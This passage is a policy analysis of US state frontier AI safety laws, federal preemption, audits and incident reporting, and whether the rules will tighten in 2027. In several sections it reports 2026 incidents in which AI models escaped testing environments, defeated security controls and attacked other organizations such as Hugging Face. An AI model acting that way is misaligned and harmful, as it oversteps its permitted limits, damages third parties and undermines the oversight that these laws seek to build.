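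These numbers help little in judging the FRONTIER Act, because most of those bills have nothing to do with catastrophic risk and Section 9 would not affect them. At the December panel, Matt Schruers, CCIA's president, gave the example of state laws that require websites to check users' ages but restrict the data needed to do it. The FRONTIER Act expressly lets states keep age-verification rules. The three frontier laws are so similar that a company can comply with all of them by following the strictest version of each rule. Schruers's argument would be stronger if a dozen states each defined an incident differently.

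State legislators object to losing the ability to respond to new risks. In June, 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter opposing the three-year freeze in the discussion draft, warning that the tech industry would use it in court to attack other state laws. Fiefia signed the letter, but he also said at the panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which is close to how the July bill divides responsibility. His strongest objections concern fraud, deepfakes and children's safety, areas where the July bill leaves states much more room.

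Alan Butler, EPIC's director, thinks Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. If it did, few states would have a reason to go further at first, and judges could resolve any direct conflicts under ordinary law. Companies would get most of the consistency they want without a federal limit on what states can require, but it would not be guaranteed, because any state could add a new duty the following year.

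### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Trahan can probably pass a floor through the new House without Obernolte. But Democrats would need at least four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, and Trump could still veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone voted.

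A floor also gives industry and Republicans less reason to support a federal law. Obernolte and Trahan's original proposal gave developers relief from state laws in return for audits and incident reports. With a floor, developers would take on the federal duties and could still face stricter state ones. The election has made a ceiling less likely, but it may not have improved the chances of passing a federal law.

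Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. At the start of December, Trahan was still reworking the bill and had not released its full text. Any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January must be reintroduced in the next one. At the December 1 panel, Butler did not expect a president to sign a comprehensive AI law within a year, and Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass one.

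States may act sooner. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November, and Fiefia, who has won a seat in Utah's Senate, plans to bring his bill back in the coming session. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would void most of the bill's main duties. Even Trahan's floor would override the bill's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents if she keeps the 72-hour federal limit.

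## Which causes of tightening exist for frontier AI laws

In late 2026, officials in California and New York proposed stricter versions of the frontier AI laws that their states had adopted in 2025. New York legislators introduced a second RAISE Act at the end of October. In November, Governor Newsom recommended that California set safety standards, require outside testing, order emergency shutdowns and cap the use of AI to design its successors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). None of these proposals had become law by early December.

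Whether these proposals pass, and whether more follow, depends partly on whether the causes that helped raise renewable electricity targets also exist for AI laws. Lawyers usually compare the AI laws with other kinds of regulation. The law firm Akerman likens Illinois's law to federal securities rules, and another firm, Cooley, likens the law's audits to those the European Union requires of large online platforms. The comparison with renewable standards is an inference from the two histories, and the history of the AI laws is barely a year long.

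### What a legislature could raise

A legislature can tighten a renewable standard by changing one number. AI laws have no single number like this, because they impose different kinds of duties and can't set a required percentage for safety as they can for renewable power. But some parts of these laws do contain numbers, and others could be made stricter in steps.

| Part of the law | Strictest rule so far | Proposal |
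|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours in New York and Illinois (15 days in California) | 48 hours in California |
| Frequency of outside reviews | Every year in Illinois, from 2028 | Every four months in Massachusetts |
| Subject of the reviews | Whether the company complied with the law | How dangerous the models are, in Massachusetts |
| Companies with the main duties | More than $500 million in annual revenue | More than $1 billion spent on frontier models over three years, in New York |
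| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million | No specific increase |
| Required safeguards | Each company chooses its own | Proven ability to shut models down, in California |

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the California proposals, and StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes New York's. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes the proposal in the Massachusetts Senate.

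California already tightens numerical requirements like these in related fields. A 2026 law makes data brokers check every 30 days, rather than every 45, for requests to delete personal information, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. A legislature can evidently make small increases in a requirement without a percentage target.

But the numbers in an AI law can be misleading. If California cut its deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, developers still wouldn't have to report attacks that fall outside the law's narrow definition of an incident.

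The last row of the table describes the biggest step, since it would replace a company's own choice of safeguard with the state's. It could also make later increases easier, because California, for example, could set a minimum standard for how securely developers must contain models during testing and then raise it. Frontier AI laws mostly lack a measurable target today, but a state could create one.

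### Auditors as a constituency

Wind and solar companies lobbied for higher targets because these brought them customers. Auditors and evaluators have a similar interest in AI laws, and some are already pressing for more legislation. In the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), AVERI, a nonprofit that wants outside auditing of frontier AI to become universal, urges Newsom to call a special session of the legislature. Andrew Freedman, who leads Fathom, which promotes independent verification, writes that his group will push the states and the federal government to require it.

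These groups aren't yet evidence of policy feedback, because no state law has created their business. Mandatory audits don't start until 2028. Akerman reports that Daniel Didech, the House sponsor of Illinois's bill, expects large accounting firms to enter the market. Those firms would be more like the wind industry, because they would have fees to protect and money to spend on lobbying.

However, the market is small. Akerman thinks the Illinois law will cover perhaps a dozen companies. If an audit cost $10 million (a made-up figure), they would together spend $120 million a year. Massachusetts's schedule would triple that to $360 million at the same price, so auditors have a reason to support it. But audits won't create the kind of local construction jobs that won over some Republicans in California and Kansas.

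Auditors also have to judge the companies that pay them. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs. Wind developers also depend on their customers, the utilities, but they don't have to publish reports on the utilities' failings. An auditor who lobbies for stricter rules may worry about losing the next contract.

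Newsom's panel suggested that the state could assign auditors to companies, which would make the audits more independent and might make auditors less afraid to lobby. The panel also proposed a surcharge on audit fees to fund CalCompute, a public cloud computing service. Researchers who use CalCompute would then have a reason to want more audits.

State agencies may be the more reliable supporters, because they don't need the developers' business and their officials will learn where a law falls short by working with it every day. New York's attorney general is hiring lawyers for a unit that will enforce the state's AI laws and propose new policies, according to Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). New York has also opened a center at Binghamton University to evaluate AI systems and help review companies' safety frameworks,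 with $55 million in donations and capital (The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*).

### Whether compliance gets cheaper

Cheap solar power let California require more renewable electricity without increasing the price of new contracts. It is much less clear that AI safety will get cheaper. The present rules cost little because, as Cooley notes, developers can meet many of the disclosure duties with the reports they already publish about new models. Audits will cost more. Fees may fall as auditors gain experience and agree on standards, but audits depend on expert labor, which doesn't get cheaper the way factory products do, and each new model may need new tests.

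A developer may worry more about how an audit report could be used against it than about the audit fee. Cooley warns that the report can become a roadmap for regulators or evidence in a lawsuit. Under one of California's new laws, however, an audit can help reduce a company's liability for harm, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

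Rules that can stop a release are likely to get more expensive over time. Suppose again that an audit costs $10 million a year, and that a state holds back a model that would have earned $100 million a week. The developer loses more in one day than it pays for the audit in a year, and the loss grows with the market for AI. So falling costs might help a state require more frequent audits, but they probably won't help it limit what developers can release.

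### What developers want

A regulated utility can usually pass the cost of a renewable standard on to local customers who have no other supplier. An AI developer's customers can switch to a rival, so the developer has a reason to resist any duty that falls on it alone, but less reason to resist one that covers all its main competitors. A company that already spends heavily on safety might even prefer such a rule.

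Anthropic seems to be in that position. It backed the Massachusetts proposal, while OpenAI supported a narrower version, according to Ya Libnan's *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. OpenAI also warned that the plan would cause confusion (Ryan, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, 2026). The Information reports that Google, too, was on the opposite side from Anthropic. In Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic supported the audits, but three trade groups opposed them. Google, Apple and Amazon are partners of one of those groups, Chamber of Progress.

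Utilities split similarly, largely by which power plants they owned. A divided industry is easier to regulate than a united one, so this cause of tightening exists for frontier AI laws. But a developer's support can be conditional. Anthropic has also drafted a federal bill that would require regular outside reviews and override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

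Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, says Congress should override state safety laws only if it sets a very strong federal standard. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthropic's draft bill doesn't contain one. Cimino promises to revise the draft so that states clearly keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in shutting down models. Still, Anthropic, the developer most in favor of stricter state laws, has offered to give up some of them in exchange for a federal law.

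### One compliance program for the whole country

Each state's renewable target applies only to electricity sold in that state. The requirement for the country as a whole is therefore a sum:

national renewable requirement = sum of each state's (target × sales)

If a state with 4 percent of the country's electricity sales raises its target by 10 points, the national requirement rises by 0.4 points. Deadlines and audits for AI developers work differently:

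effective deadline for a national developer = shortest deadline in any state where it operates

If that same state cut its reporting deadline to 24 hours, every large developer operating there would need staff who could report that quickly, and would have little reason to run a slower system for other states. For this reason, Akerman thinks Illinois's law may become the de facto national baseline if Congress doesn't act.

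This is the most important cause of tightening that was absent for electricity. It makes competition between states less necessary, because one willing legislature can raise the standard for everyone. Other states can then copy that standard at little extra cost to developers, but they have less reason to do so.

It also makes the standard more fragile. When Kansas made its renewable standard voluntary, California's requirements didn't change. But only Illinois requires annual audits of frontier developers, so if its legislature repealed that requirement, no developer would have to be audited. The requirement would be much less vulnerable to repeal if two or three states had it, even though the second and third laws would add almost nothing while the first was in force.

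The effect is also weaker for rules about where a company can offer its models. New York's second RAISE Act would let the attorney general ask a court to restrict a model's deployment in New York, but the developer could still sell it elsewhere. The bill would also let a state office limit the computing power companies use for training. That limit would have a national effect, because a company trains a model once for all its customers. Akerman already expects opponents to argue that Illinois's law in effect dictates conduct nationwide, and a limit on training would strengthen that argument.

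### Requiring what companies already do

California's large utilities were ahead of their renewable energy target when the legislature raised it in 2018. Leading AI developers have been even further ahead of what frontier AI laws require, since these laws mostly call for safety frameworks that the developers had already published.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares state bills through June 2026. It finds that the most burdensome bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. The newer bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan no longer included requirements for a full shutdown.

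If laws follow industry practice, they can tighten only when practice does, and practice has since tightened. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both say they will commit to third-party monitoring. The Axios article reports that developers were already working toward the kind of shutdown switch Newsom wants. A law requiring either measure would mainly bind companies that have not promised it, and would stop the others from dropping their promises.

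Spare compliance therefore exists for outside reviews and, to a lesser extent, shutdown plans. Much less exists for a government limit on computing power.

### Voters, parties and presidential candidates

More than half of voters in the November 2026 midterms told an NBC exit poll that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidates, according to Lau and colleagues. This result shows that AI has become an election issue, but not that voters want audits. The question combined AI with data centers, and people may object to data centers because of their electricity bills or the land used. Axios reports that politicians in both parties were using dislike of data centers against their opponents.

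The AI laws have an advantage over renewable standards because consumers won't see a charge for AI audits on a monthly bill. Tightening them may also depend less on one-party control. Illinois's House passed its audit requirement 110 to 0, though a bill that lets the state halt a model would probably divide the parties more.

Politicians' ambition may matter as much as public opinion. Newsom, Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker and former vice president Kamala Harris all spoke publicly about AI in the same week of September 2026, and Axios describes all three as possible rivals for the presidency in 2028. This competition is between politicians who want the same nomination, not between states, and it might fade once the party has chosen a candidate.

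California's governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has come closest to describing a competitive ratchet. After Newsom released his recommendations, Becerra said that California had the country's first frontier AI safety law but not yet the strongest, and that this would begin to change in January. Illinois had overtaken California about four months earlier. Becerra may already have wanted stricter rules, though, and found the comparison useful. By contrast, no official quoted in the coverage of California's electricity laws gave falling behind another state as a reason to act.

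### Did the 2026 incidents move any bills?

States raised their renewable electricity targets without a disaster to prompt each increase. The nearest equivalent was California's electricity crisis, which came before the state's first standard in 2002. For AI laws, the obvious candidates for a triggering event are the incidents of 2026, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of testing environments and attacked other organizations.

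The incidents can't explain Illinois's audit requirement, because the legislature passed it in May and the attack on Hugging Face came in July. They also can't explain why California legislators proposed SB 813 and AB 1405, the bills on AI auditors. *California lawmakers partner on pair of AI regulation bills* (Webster, 2026) reports that both were already moving in June. The incidents may have helped them pass, since OpenAI changed its position on California's bills in September, but the timing is the only evidence for this.

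The evidence is much better for what Newsom did next. On September 18 he signed California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which cites AI agents that defeated security controls and hacked other companies. The order sped up work on the new auditor laws and directed state agencies to study four amendments to existing law. One would widen the definition of a reportable incident to cover the recent incidents. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) gives the Hugging Face attack as an example. The order doesn't mention Illinois's audits or New York's shorter deadline.

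Newsom's change of mind is useful evidence because the governor, his party and the state stayed the same. In 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and a shutdown switch, warning that it could hold back innovation. Two years later he asked his agencies how to require both. But other things had changed besides the incidents. Developers had become more willing to accept outside evaluators, an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a widely read warning about the technology, and Newsom was preparing for a likely presidential campaign.

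In New York, the sponsors of the second RAISE Act also cited the recent incidents, and parts of the bill respond to problems those incidents exposed. Ben Snyder of Encode, an advocacy group, told StateScoop that outside researchers investigating the Hugging Face attack had only a few days and limited access to information. The bill would require state-licensed examiners to evaluate companies' safety practices.

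The incidents clearly prompted an executive order and probably prompted several proposals, but they have not yet led to a statute that requires developers to do more.

Incidents are also an unreliable cause of repeated tightening. Public alarm about an attack fades, whereas a solar industry keeps growing between votes and can lobby at each one. If a stricter law prevents the next incident, it also removes the best argument for tightening the law again. The pressure would last only if new models kept causing incidents, which is possible but undesirable.

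### The case that the laws will rise

Supporters of this view include Becerra, Snyder and Freedman. The recent alarm supports their case, and so does the fact that California has started to build the institutions that a stricter law would need. SB 813 became law in September without requiring audits. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that by December Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, had proposed a bill to set safety standards and make evaluations mandatory. This is close to what the theory of policy sequencing predicts. California began to remove one obstacle, the lack of qualified auditors, and now a legislator wants to require companies to use auditors.

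The sequence could also work across state lines. Newsom's order requires California to publish criteria for certifying evaluators by May 1, 2027, eight months before Illinois's audits begin. A developer could hire an evaluator certified in California to meet its audit duty in Illinois.

A second argument is that these laws produce the evidence for their own revision. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, says California's SB 53 was meant to generate information about risks for later policies, and "should not" be the final chapter. One of the authors has since joined Anthropic and one of the advisers OpenAI, which is relevant because the law lets companies design their own safeguards. But the argument is sound within limits. Legislators will learn what they have missed from the incident reports a law requires, unless it defines an incident so narrowly that they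 receive none.

### The case that they will become a ceiling

CSIS's comparison provides the best evidence for the opposite view. It describes what happens to strict provisions between a bill's introduction and the governor's signature. SB 53 and New York's first RAISE Act both included audit requirements until legislators or the governor removed them. The comparison stops in June, before the attack on Hugging Face, but it is still relevant because the new proposals are at the stage where those bills also looked strict.

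OpenAI wants states to require no more than frameworks, incident reports and audits. If enough states settled on that list, a legislator who wanted to require safeguards would have to explain why one state should depart from a national norm. Akerman thinks that if a court struck down Illinois's law, or the state repealed it under federal pressure, states might have little room left to regulate generative AI.

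California has also lost its most persistent sponsor of AI bills, Scott Wiener, who has won a seat in Congress. Electricity targets rose partly because the same few legislators kept reintroducing their bills after defeats, and it isn't clear who will do that for AI if McNerney's bill fails.

Each side is probably right about different parts of the law. At least one state is likely to require wider incident reports or outside reviews, because California's next governor supports both and they resemble what leading developers have already promised to do. Fewer of the causes of tightening apply to limits on computing power or on AI that designs its successors. Such limits would cost developers more as the market grows, and companies aren't already complying with them.

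### Tests for the 2027 sessions

California's new legislature convenes on December 7. Once Becerra takes office, he can call a special session, which could allow a new law to take effect immediately. The next year should therefore give some fairly clear results.

| What to watch | Evidence of a ratchet | Evidence of a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| California's evaluation bill | Developers must have their models tested | Testing stays voluntary |
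| California's incident reports | A developer would have to report an attack like July's | The deadline gets shorter but the definition stays narrow |
| New York's second RAISE Act | Licensed examiners survive in the final text | Only extra reports survive |
| Illinois's audits | Still due on January 1, 2028 | The legislature delays or narrows them |
| Required safeguards | A state sets a minimum standard, or requires proof that a developer can shut a model down | Every law still lets companies choose |

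The details of an audit requirement will matter as much as whether it passes. In his comment on Newsom's recommendations, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, pointed out that they let the legislature decide who selects and pays the evaluators. A bill that lets developers choose their own evaluators would be weaker than it appears.

Illinois may be the most informative test, because keeping a scheduled requirement takes less political effort than passing a new law. If the legislature finishes its 2027 session without changing the 2028 start date for audits, the audits will probably take effect as written. Colorado, by contrast, replaced its broader AI law before developers had to comply.

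None of these results alone would show that states are competing. If California and New York both tighten their laws in the spring, they may be responding to the same attacks. Competition would be the more likely explanation if California made evaluations mandatory, no serious incident followed, and New York or Illinois then went further and cited California's law.
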